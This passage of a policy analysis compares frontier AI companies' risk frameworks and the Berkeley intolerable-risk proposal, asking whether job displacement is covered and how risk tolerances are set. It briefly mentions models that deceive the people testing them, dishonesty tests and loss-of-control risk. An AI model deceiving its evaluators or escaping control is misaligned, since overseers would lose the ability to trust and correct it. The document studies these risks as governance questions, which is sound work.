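A 20% chance of losing the 2.5 million office jobs, at $210 billion in lost pay, gives

0.2 × $210 billion = $42 billion.

Job displacement has the higher expected damage here, but only if all the lost pay counts as damage. If 70% of it is offset by higher profits or lower prices, the net loss is $63 billion and the expected damage falls to $12.6 billion, less than the pandemic's. The ranking depends on this accounting choice and on two probabilities that nobody knows well. Anthropic could reasonably have ranked the pandemic first, but its criteria do not require this.

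In the February report's section on benefits, Anthropic argues that staying at the frontier lets it inform the public about AI, for example with data on how AI could affect the economy and the job market. Having found the risks in its four priority areas to be low, it concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Anthropic therefore counts research on job loss as a benefit but does not count any job loss that its models cause as a cost. It says that its argument may rely more on the benefits if risks rise, which would make this omission more serious.

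The August 2026 report kept the same priorities. As Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it covers autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. He found it odd that the main list still left out cyber risks. Anthropic does extensive work on cyberattacks, so a risk's absence from the list does not show that the company considers it trivial.

### What the Economic Index measures

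The Economic Index measures what people use Claude for. It relies on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models while protecting their privacy. In the method Anthropic introduced in February 2025, a Claude model matches a sample of conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. A conversation about balancing a ledger, for example, would match a bookkeeping task even if the user was a shop owner.

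The Index then classifies how the user and Claude divided the work. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task with little further discussion, or if Claude repeatedly corrects its work using feedback such as error messages. It counts the conversation as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude, asks for an explanation in order to learn, or has Claude check work the user has already done.

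In the first report, augmentation accounted for 57% of conversations and automation for 43%. In the September 2025 report, automation had risen to 49%, slightly more than augmentation, but it fell back to about 45% in data from November 2025. These figures cover Claude's chat application. In the September report, 77% of use by businesses that had connected Claude to their own software followed an automation pattern. That figure is probably more relevant to employment, because a firm that builds Claude into its accounts system may be redesigning the work rather than helping one employee with it.

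Even so, neither category corresponds to an effect on jobs. If a bookkeeper hands Claude the monthly reconciliation, the Index would record automation, but the bookkeeper may keep the job and spend the time saved advising clients. Another bookkeeper might work through each problem with Claude and become productive enough that the employer doesn't replace a colleague who retires. The Index would record this second case as augmentation, although it involves job displacement and the first does not.

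The automated share of conversations can also fall while the amount of automated work rises. If automation dropped from 49% to 45% of conversations while the total doubled from 100 million to 200 million, the number of automated conversations would rise from 49 million to 90 million. The data also exclude the use of rival models and the vacancies that employers decide not to advertise. To connect use with employment, researchers need payroll records and surveys of firms.

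The Index can still show which kinds of work people are starting to hand over to AI, perhaps well before government statistics do. It is useful for deciding which occupations to examine more closely, but not for counting lost jobs.

### Policies for different degrees of disruption

In October 2025 Anthropic published possible policy responses, grouped by how much disruption AI might cause. The first group would suit almost any scenario. It included grants for training workers, tax incentives for employers to retain and retrain staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for AI infrastructure.

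For moderate disruption, Anthropic suggested assistance for workers displaced by AI, modelled on American programmes for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. It also raised the idea of taxing computing power or tokens, the small units of text that models process. For faster and more severe disruption, its ideas included national wealth funds with stakes in AI, new or modernised value-added taxes, and other ways to raise revenue as AI takes a larger share of the economy.

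The sequence makes sense, because training grants are useful even if AI displaces few people, while a national wealth fund is hard to justify unless AI shifts much income from workers to owners. But nearly all of these measures need a government to act. A token tax would cost Anthropic money, but only after legislators passed it. Anthropic did not include corresponding steps for itself, such as releasing a model more slowly under moderate disruption or withholding some of its functions under severe disruption.

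### Whether an economic finding can hold back a model

If Anthropic's economists concluded, before a new Claude model's general release, that it would lead employers to cut 300,000 bookkeeping jobs within a year, the policy would not require any safeguard, because none of its four thresholds covers job losses. The finding could appear in a Risk Report, because Anthropic treats its four threat models as a minimum and allows the report to include other considerations material to its analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would then decide how to respond.

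The policy's specific commitments to delay would not apply either, because they concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Neither condition depends on what happens to the 300,000 bookkeepers.

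Anthropic could still delay the model. When it revised the policy in April 2026, it clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. An economic finding could therefore influence a release, but Anthropic has no published rule requiring anyone to request such a finding, respond to it or explain why the company went ahead.

Anthropic does sometimes use this freedom. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and put general releases of new frontier models on hold, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the company but reproduces its chief executive's announcement. The reasons were security, the model's alignment with human intentions, and the need to detect misuse better. Anthropic therefore accepted a costly delay without a binding rule requiring it, but all three reasons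 concern kinds of danger that the policy already covers.

The company's proposals for legislation also leave employment out of their headings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recommends five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Slower progress would give workers and employers more time to adapt, but he proposes a wait of only 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor, while retraining for another occupation takes years.

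In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic and social impacts". If he is right, Anthropic's safeguards do least to reduce the harms outside its policy.

### Measurement without a threshold

Anthropic has good reasons to keep the two programmes apart. Economists know more about labour markets than the people who test models for weapons knowledge, and only legislators can change taxes or unemployment benefits. Separation may also protect the research. If a finding about bookkeepers could block a valuable product, executives would have a reason to influence the finding or stop paying for the study. But the same conflict of interest affects tests for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic addresses it there by providing for outside review.

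The argument that governments are better placed to act also applies to the risks that the policy covers. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies governed all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. It includes biological weapons in the policy without waiting for this. It lists what it will do by itself alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the more ambitious industry list alone. The policy could include the same two lists for job displacement. Anthropic might promise to publish its own forecasts for the most affected occupations, and recommend that all developers do the same.

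Critics can object that measurement commits a company to nothing unless some result would require it to act. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, by contrast, gave outsiders something to check the company against. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, where the threshold requires a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it. They could disagree about this only because Anthropic had published a number. The company has never said what share of automation would be too high, so nobody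 can accuse it of ignoring a share of 49%.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy after METR published its findings. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

But the same case shows the limits of a threshold. Anthropic revised this one twice in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", even though most of the evidence comes from inside the company. A threshold for job displacement would depend on evidence from thousands of other employers. Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching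 the next level of capability. It gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. Adding job displacement to the policy now would bring more scrutiny but would not by itself stop a release.

On balance, the objection justifies a modest link between the two programmes, but not yet a fixed limit on job losses. The policy already requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed publicly. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule for occupations in which the Index shows a sharp rise in automation. It would have to investigate the occupation and publish its findings, but would not need to know how many jobs had disappeared.

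## Google DeepMind and eight other companies: what they cover and what tolerance they state

Nine more companies have published frontier AI risk frameworks: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. None appears to list job displacement among the risks it manages. None appears to state a numerical risk tolerance for biological weapons or cyberattacks either, so the lack of a limit on job loss partly reflects a wider weakness in how these frameworks set tolerances.

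### The nine frameworks compared

G42 is an AI group in the United Arab Emirates, Naver is a South Korean internet company, Cohere sells language models to businesses, and Magic is a start-up that builds AI for programmers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the nine companies with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

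These twelve companies are only part of the industry. Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Three of the nine companies issued new versions of their frameworks in the first half of 2026: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). For the other six, the risks below are those METR listed in December 2025. METR did not compare what companies ask of their customers, so the last column mostly gives these six developers' own safeguards. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

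| Company | Risks covered | Employment or economic harm | How it expresses thresholds | Customers and safeguards after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | No mention of job loss; one threshold concerns replacing Google's AI researchers | Capability levels described in words | No duties for customers; Google may verify users and moderate accounts |
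| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | No mention of job loss; autonomy thresholds use hours and days of human labour | Four levels, from low to critical, for the first three risks | Customers must respect prohibited uses and will probably need to evaluate risks that depend on context |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | None among the listed risks | A critical capability threshold for each risk | Amazon's own refusals and monitoring |
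| xAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | No mention of job loss | Risk tiers without published figures | Customers can report incidents; features may vary by type of customer |
| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | Discrimination, which can cost people jobs | Risk scores that decide who must approve a model | Intended use affects which risks NVIDIA considers |
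| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | Discrimination, which can cost people jobs | Likelihood and severity, from low to very high | Cohere's own refusals and monitoring |
| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | None among the listed risks | Capability thresholds with four levels | G42's own safeguards, detailed for three of the levels |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | None among the listed risks | No capability thresholds | Naver's own safeguards |
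| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, biological weapons | None among the listed risks | Illustrative capability levels and benchmark scores | Magic's own safeguards |

Several of the larger companies handle other risks outside their frontier AI frameworks. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* refers to a broader responsible AI practice with eight dimensions. Google DeepMind and Microsoft also have broader programmes, but neither says in its framework whether that programme covers employment.

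### Google DeepMind: a slow harm that counts

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, starts from severe harms and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to cause them. It uses these as thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google DeepMind updated for the new version, that the tracked levels should help to catch less extreme risks sooner. So far the tracked levels cover only CBRN weapons and misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human intentions.

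Google DeepMind sets a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation even though the damage may take time. It cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons against very costly security measures. OpenAI and Meta use similar facts to decide whether a risk belongs in their frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's approach, the slow pace of job displacement would justify lighter safeguards rather than exclusion. Unlike job displacement, however, manipulation involves misuse of the model.

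Google DeepMind also has a threshold for a model that can replace any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic's comparable threshold allows up to five times the cost, so Google DeepMind's is a better indicator of when replacing staff becomes worthwhile. However, Google DeepMind's threshold is meant to guard against theft of the model, misalignment, misuse and "structural risks". Google DeepMind does not define "structural risks", but writers on AI often use the term for harms that arise from AI's effects on society without anyone misusing it, which could include job loss.

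Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the capability levels. A model that replaced 2.5 million office workers would pass if it had none of the listed dangerous abilities. If a model does reach a level, Google DeepMind asks whether safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models can do, and how often similar harms have occurred. It publishes no figure for what is acceptable and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

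### Microsoft: autonomy measured in human labour

Microsoft's thresholds for advanced autonomy come closest to describing a model that could take over ordinary jobs. At the low level, a model can complete a few basic tasks that would take a person less than an hour. At the medium level, it can do tasks that would take a person a few hours, but it needs help with complex errors. At the high level, it can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, or match an expert on the vast majority of coding tasks. At the critical level, it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

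If closing a company's monthly accounts takes a bookkeeper three days, a model that could do this and a range of similar work unaided would reach the high level. Microsoft would then have to review the model and apply safeguards until it rated low or medium, and would pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce the risk. Taken literally, these rules would keep a capable office assistant off the market until Microsoft had made it less autonomous.

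Microsoft probably does not intend that. Its framework covers threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety, so its safeguards would presumably target dangerous uses of autonomy. Microsoft does not explain how a refusal or a monitoring system would lower a score based on days of labour. It also screens models with tests of general abilities such as mathematical reasoning, and excludes tests of "application-oriented" abilities such as predicting financial markets, so it would probably exclude a bookkeeping test too.

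Microsoft gives customers more responsibility than Google DeepMind or xAI does. It documents a model's abilities, limits and prohibited uses, and identifies remaining risks that depend on how people deploy the model. Its example is bias or discrimination, which it says customers will likely need to evaluate and reduce themselves. The same reasoning applies to job displacement, since the employer decides whether to dismiss a bookkeeper or give her other work. But Microsoft does not mention this risk to employers or ask them to estimate how many jobs would be affected.

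### Whether NVIDIA and Cohere could score an economic harm

METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere, unlike most companies, emphasise risks in particular areas of use as well as catastrophic risks. Both include unlawful discrimination. A recruitment model that rejects older applicants harms their livelihoods, so these two frameworks do cover some socioeconomic harm. Discrimination differs from displacement, however, because a firm that illegally rejects one applicant usually hires another, while a firm that automates the job may lawfully hire nobody.

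NVIDIA multiplies three quantities to measure risk:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability.

This formula can cover gradual, nonviolent harms such as job displacement, but how it ranks them depends on how somebody has drawn up the scales. Suppose that each quantity runs from 1 to 5 and that, as in many engineering methods of this type, harms that are harder to detect score higher for observability. In an invented example, an analyst might give a biological attack 1 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 2 for observability, for a product of 10. Displacement of office workers might get 4, 3 and 4, for a product of 48. This result deserves caution because severity scores of 5 and 3 imply that the attack is less than twice as bad as the layoffs, which few people would accept if the attack killed thousands.

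NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* also gives each model a risk score, which it links to the "maximum permissible harm" under the company's principles for trustworthy AI. The score mainly determines how much scrutiny the model receives, although that phrase suggests a tolerance. A model at level 4 needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of a business unit, while one at level 5 needs approval from an independent committee. NVIDIA could apply the same procedure to a model expected to displace many workers, but it would first have to add displacement to its list and decide how much was permissible.

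Cohere considers what harms its models' abilities could cause, then rates each harm's likelihood and severity in words, from low to very high. This method could also rate job losses, so displacement is absent because of which harms Cohere chose to cover. Cohere excludes self-replicating AI and radiological and nuclear risks because it considers studies of their likelihood and real-world harm too immature. That objection would be weaker for job losses, which researchers can at least study using payroll records and surveys.

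### The numbers xAI published and withdrew

xAI, which develops the Grok models, once came closer to a quantitative tolerance than Google DeepMind or Microsoft. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published that August, it was concerned with attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues gave it partial credit for this. The figures describe how severe an attack must be to count, but say nothing about how likely such an attack may be before xAI considers the risk unacceptable. They also cover only weapons of mass destruction and terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so $1 billion in lost wages would not qualify.

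The framework also set two limits on test scores. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Estimating the risk from the first limit would require knowing how many dangerous questions people ask and how often an answer leads to an attack.

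Suppose that users ask 10,000 such questions a year and the model answers 500 of them. If one answer in 100,000 leads to an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is

500 × 0.00001 × $1 billion = $5 million a year.

If only one answer in 10 million does so, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The test score is the same in both cases, although the risk differs by a factor of 100.

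In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025), xAI still promised quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 version contains neither the test limits nor the casualty and damage figures. xAI now says that it estimates the probability and severity of each risk, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if the result is acceptable. That is the right procedure for applying a quantitative tolerance, but xAI does not state one.

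Some of the new methods, including market analysis, expert panels and surveys of how models affect people, would suit a study of employment. xAI says that it may assess risks beyond its four main ones and recognises that the harms it covers may affect "society as a whole", but it is not required to apply any of this to jobs.

### How the December 2025 study scored risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI judged the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for a statement that a company "may" do something than for a firm commitment. One researcher initially scored the first three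 groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores.

For full credit on risk tolerance, a company had to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area. It could start by doing this in words, for example by describing a scenario it must prevent. A separate criterion was a tolerance that combined severity with probability. Other criteria were whether the company had sought outside or public guidance on its tolerance, and whether it had justified any departure from industry norms.

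All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance overall. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the rest scored below 10%. Eight of the twelve scored at least 25% on the criterion for stating a tolerance in words. On that criterion, Meta scored 75% because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it. No company stated an acceptable combination of probability and severity.

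The study treats a capability threshold as an indicator of risk and scores it separately from the risk tolerance. Without an explicit tolerance, a company's choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. Suppose two developers have the same threshold, a model that can help a beginner attack a payment network. One releases its model after safeguards reduce the added yearly probability of a $20 billion attack to 0.1 percentage points, and the other does so at 0.5 percentage points. The first has accepted an expected loss of $20 million a year and the second $100 million. An outsider who reads only the thresholds would think the developers were equally cautious.

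By the same logic, a developer that sells a bookkeeping model with no safeguard against job displacement has implicitly accepted any amount of displacement that follows. Even if employers and governments bear most of the responsibility, nothing in the developer's framework would make it act differently if the job losses were ten times as large.

### What a low score shows

A low score means that a company has published little that outsiders could use to judge its decisions. The company may still be careful, with strict internal rules that it keeps private. A high score doesn't guarantee good conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public account of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing its test results.

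The study also checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it is adequate, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Cohere had the lowest overall score of the twelve, at 8%, but that score does not show that it did best at explaining how it prioritises risks by likelihood and severity, which would be useful for job loss.

The benchmark is demanding by design, and the authors say it may set a standard that a young industry cannot yet meet. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. For risk analysis, that company would score 39%. The authors suggest that the industry may still lack the methods it needs to analyse risks, whereas many companies could improve their governance by copying others.

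Other evaluators also rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is a reason not to read much into G42's exact position.

The scores are somewhat out of date. They cover the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework and xAI's framework of August 2025, and Microsoft has since added loss of control and manipulation to its list of risks. But the weakness on numbers has persisted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the updated frameworks of five leading developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

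Some companies have removed numbers they once gave, so companies are not steadily moving towards numerical limits, even for the dangers at the centre of these frameworks. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–24 rate of AI progress as an example of what would cross one of its thresholds for automated research. Since September 2025 it has required only that progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. xAI dropped its numerical test limits in 2026.

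### A general weakness and a choice of scope

The lack of numerical tolerances is a general weakness of the nine companies' frameworks, separate from their choice to leave job displacement out of scope. If the companies set a number for every risk they now cover, Google DeepMind might state the highest yearly probability it would accept of a cyberattack causing $20 billion in damage. That would improve its framework considerably, but the framework would still not cover job displacement. If the companies only added job displacement, they would probably promise to prevent "severe disruption" to employment without saying whether that meant 100,000 jobs or 10 million.

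A framework could probably do very well in the scoring study without mentioning employment. The study suggests four areas for companies to cover: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research or loss of control. It does penalise companies that do not explain why they leave risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on that criterion.

The companies manage biological and cyber risks without a numerical limit, by describing dangerous abilities and judging the safeguards, so not knowing what limit to set for job displacement does not by itself justify leaving it out. A better justification is that those descriptions at least identify the abilities an attacker would need, whereas job displacement depends largely on employers. A company that wanted to include it would therefore have to monitor what its customers do with the model, and few of the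 safeguards in these nine frameworks would help with that.

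## The Berkeley proposal: an intolerable-risk threshold for job loss

None of the twelve companies sets a threshold for job loss, but researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have drafted one. Deepika Raman and colleagues at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* in February 2025 to help companies and governments keep the promises they had made in Seoul. They recommend thresholds in eight categories, which Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) list for a general audience in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy; persuasion and manipulation; deception; toxicity, such as hate speech; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption, which includes job loss. The threshold for job loss is a single sentence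 with no numbers, and whether a model crosses it depends as much on a country's welfare system as on the model.

### Why the authors looked beyond dangerous capabilities

The Berkeley group's working paper of November 2024 concentrated on dangerous capabilities. The 2025 paper is broader because its authors think that small harms can add up to an intolerable outcome, and that some harms depend more on where a model is used, and by how many people, than on what it can do. They therefore want thresholds to reflect financial losses, threats to human rights and a lower quality of life as well as deaths and damaged infrastructure. They include decent work and an adequate standard of living among the rights that automation could threaten in the long term.

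OpenAI and Meta cite a harm's slow pace and the chance of repairing it as grounds for leaving it out of their frameworks. Raman and colleagues instead use remedies to set priorities, and suggest starting with the risks that have the fewest feasible defences. For example, they would set a firm threshold earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a software patch is cheaper and quicker than a physical defence against a pathogen. By this reasoning, unemployment benefits would make job loss a lower priority but would not exclude it.

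The Berkeley proposal also abandons the search for one universal list of AI risks, on the grounds that people's view of a risk depends on their position. It cites the sociologists von Scheve and Lange, who observe that a possible harm looks like a risk to those who make the decision and like a danger to those who have to live with it. Automating a bookkeeper's job, for example, would probably look like a risk to the employer and a danger to the bookkeeper.

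The Berkeley proposal's evidence on employment is thin, though its concern may still be right. According to the proposal, widespread automation could suddenly shift the demand for workers, undermine social stability, and increase inequality within and between countries. But one of the sources it cites is a news story about an Amazon recruitment tool that was biased against women, which is a case of discrimination rather than job loss. Another citation, to the World Economic Forum, leads to an article about climate change and poverty.

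### Three conditions in one sentence

The threshold applies to systems "capable of displacing a substantial number of jobs" where, without adequate mitigations such as basic income or distributed ownership, large groups of people become impoverished "with no means to subsist". A basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. The proposal does not define distributed ownership, but the term presumably means that many people hold shares in the businesses that profit from AI.

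The sentence combines three conditions of different kinds:

| Condition | What it describes | Who can change it | What has no number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can displace many jobs | A model's capability | The developer | How many jobs are "substantial" |
| Adequate mitigations are missing | Public policy | Mainly governments | How much support is "adequate" |
| Large groups cannot subsist | A social outcome | Governments, employers and households together | How many people are a "large" group, and what they need to live on |

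A developer controls only the first condition, and only partly. It chooses what to train a model to do, what to charge and whom to sell to, but employers decide whether to dismiss anyone.

The second and third conditions overlap. After jobs are lost, the obvious way to judge whether the mitigations were adequate is to check whether anyone became destitute, so the second condition adds little to the third. The second condition is more useful before a release, because a regulator can read a benefits law before there is any resulting poverty to observe.

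It is also unclear whether the poverty must have already occurred or only be foreseeable. The proposal's stated aim is to prevent intolerable harm rather than respond to it, so the threshold must refer to foreseeable poverty. Otherwise it would do nothing until people had already lost their livelihoods. Somebody therefore has to forecast the poverty.

The threshold is a limit on destitution, although it is listed under "socioeconomic disruption". A bookkeeper who loses a $60,000 salary and then lives on a basic income of $14,000 does not count towards it, because she can still subsist. Lower wages, worse jobs and the concentration of economic power do not count either, unless they leave people with nothing to live on.

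Raman and colleagues propose testing any threshold by whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. The job-loss threshold fails this test because its wording doesn't settle how many lost jobs are substantial. One evaluator might regard 200,000 as enough, while another might require five million.

The Berkeley researchers would probably concede this, since they offer their eight sets of thresholds as a starting point. Ideally, they write, each would come with a stated risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood. Koessler and colleagues give a template for cybercrime, in which the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A version for employment might be that a model must not raise the probability of X more people becoming destitute by more than Y percentage points,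 though somebody would still have to choose X and Y.

### The same model in two countries

A hypothetical example shows how much the second condition matters. Countries A and B each have 10 million workers, and the same AI model displaces 500,000 of them in each. A year later, 200,000 of the displaced workers in each country have found other work and 300,000 have not. A person needs $10,000 a year to live in either country.

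Country A pays unemployed people $14,000 a year for as long as they are out of work. This costs

300,000 × $14,000 = $4.2 billion a year,

and nobody who lost a job to the model falls below the subsistence level. In country B, benefits stop after three months. Of the 300,000 people still out of work, 100,000 can live on savings or a partner's wages, and the other 200,000 have nothing. They make up 2% of the workforce. If 2% is a large group, the model has crossed the threshold in country B but not in country A, although its abilities and the number of lost jobs are identical.

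This is a sensible way to describe harm. The unemployed are much better off in country A, and a limit that ignored the difference would miss what matters most to them. Raman and colleagues make a similar point about damaged infrastructure, which a rich country may be able to afford when a poorer one can't. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the same capability may be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on the mitigations available.

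It is much harder to base a release decision on this threshold. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could offer it in country A, where the model is within the threshold, and withhold it from country B, where it is not. But suppose that 50,000 of the displaced workers in country B answered telephones for companies in country A. Those companies could still replace them with the model, even though nobody in country B is allowed to use it. To protect those workers, the developer would have to restrict its customers in country A.

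The verdict can also change after release. If a new government in country A cuts the benefit to $4,000, the model may cross the threshold there without changing. A developer that hosts the model could then withdraw it, though businesses would by then depend on it. Withdrawal would be impossible if the developer had published the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) for anyone to download. Raman and colleagues stress this difference in discussing the risks of open models.

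A developer could also try to satisfy the second condition instead of limiting the first. In country B, $2 billion a year would bring all 200,000 destitute workers up to the subsistence level. The developer might contribute to a fund that pays this, or delay the release until the government had created one. The threshold would then be a condition on release rather than a ban. This is consistent with the authors' view that crossing a threshold need not always halt development or deployment, and may instead call for stronger risk management. But they do not say which response they intend for job loss.

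### Margins of safety, base cases and imperfect thresholds

The paper develops its general principles more fully than its sentence on jobs. One principle is to leave a margin of safety by setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk rather than a "severe" one. For weapons, the paper quantifies this. A model crosses the threshold if it raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 35%. It also crosses if it closes half the gap between a beginner's performance and an expert's, provided the gain is at least 10 points. If beginners score 20 out of 100 on a test and experts score 80, the threshold is 50.

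The margin is there partly because people can often get around a model's safeguards. The Berkeley proposal recommends that some thresholds ignore safeguards altogether, yet its job-loss threshold gives full credit for mitigations. A basic income can fail too, though in different ways. For example, a government may run short of money or write rules that exclude freelancers. To apply the same caution to job loss, a regulator would count only support already funded and in law, and would act well before anyone's savings ran out.

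A margin also helps with uncertain estimates. Suppose the limit is 200,000 destitute people and economists forecast 150,000, with a plausible range of 50,000 to 400,000. The central estimate is within the limit, but the range extends above it. The authors say such an overlap should prompt more research with a larger sample. That works for a laboratory test, but it may not resolve the uncertainty in a forecast of job losses, which exists mainly because nobody knows what employers will do.

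Another principle is to compare a model with an appropriate base case. For weapons, researchers run "uplift" studies, in which some participants plan a mock attack with the internet alone and others also have the AI model. Experts score both sets of plans, and the difference shows how much the model helped. The authors warn against using only earlier AI models as the base case, because that would allow "risk creep". If ten successive models each displaced another 40,000 workers, none would stand out against its predecessor, but together they would have displaced 400,000.

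For employment, the right base case is an economy without the model, and no such economy exists to observe. Economists can compare occupations or regions that adopt AI at different speeds, but this comparison is weaker than a laboratory experiment because they usually cannot assign participants at random. It also mostly becomes available after the model's release.

Despite these difficulties, Raman and colleagues advise aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since evidence is scarce and some harms may be impossible to undo. They would set a cautious limit early and revise it. This advice is more persuasive for weapons than for jobs, where blocking a useful model also means losing output.

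The Berkeley proposal does not allow such benefits to justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits against risks only below the threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of intolerable risk to the treaties that prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those treaties ban the weapon itself, and no compensation scheme for victims would make it lawful. Under the Berkeley threshold for job loss, by contrast, adequate compensation makes the same model tolerable. An absolute rule may be right for mass destitution, but it makes the exact position of the threshold very important, and the proposal gives no number for it.

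### What the misinformation case suggests

The paper works through three cases in detail: weapons, models that deceive the people testing them, and misinformation. Job loss is not among them, and misinformation is the closest to it because it can do serious damage gradually, through ordinary use and without an attacker. The authors think a dangerous ability to help with weapons might justify stopping development, while misinformation might justify limits on particular uses.

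They begin by separating the production of false statements from the harm those statements cause. Tests of factual accuracy can measure the first, as can tests of calibration, which compare a model's confidence with its record. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in a set of answers, about 90% of them should be right. The harm depends on context, since false statements do little harm in a novel and a great deal in legal advice. To estimate it, they look at where people use the model, how far and how fast its errors spread, and whether anyone can reverse the effects. For spread, they point to a six-level scale that runs from circulation within one community on one platform to a response from policymakers.

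Finally, the proposal sets stricter limits for more sensitive uses. A model with high uncertainty and high estimated risk should not be used for these, even if it is acceptable elsewhere. For healthcare, the proposal suggests borrowing existing product standards, such as 95% reliability shown with 95% confidence.

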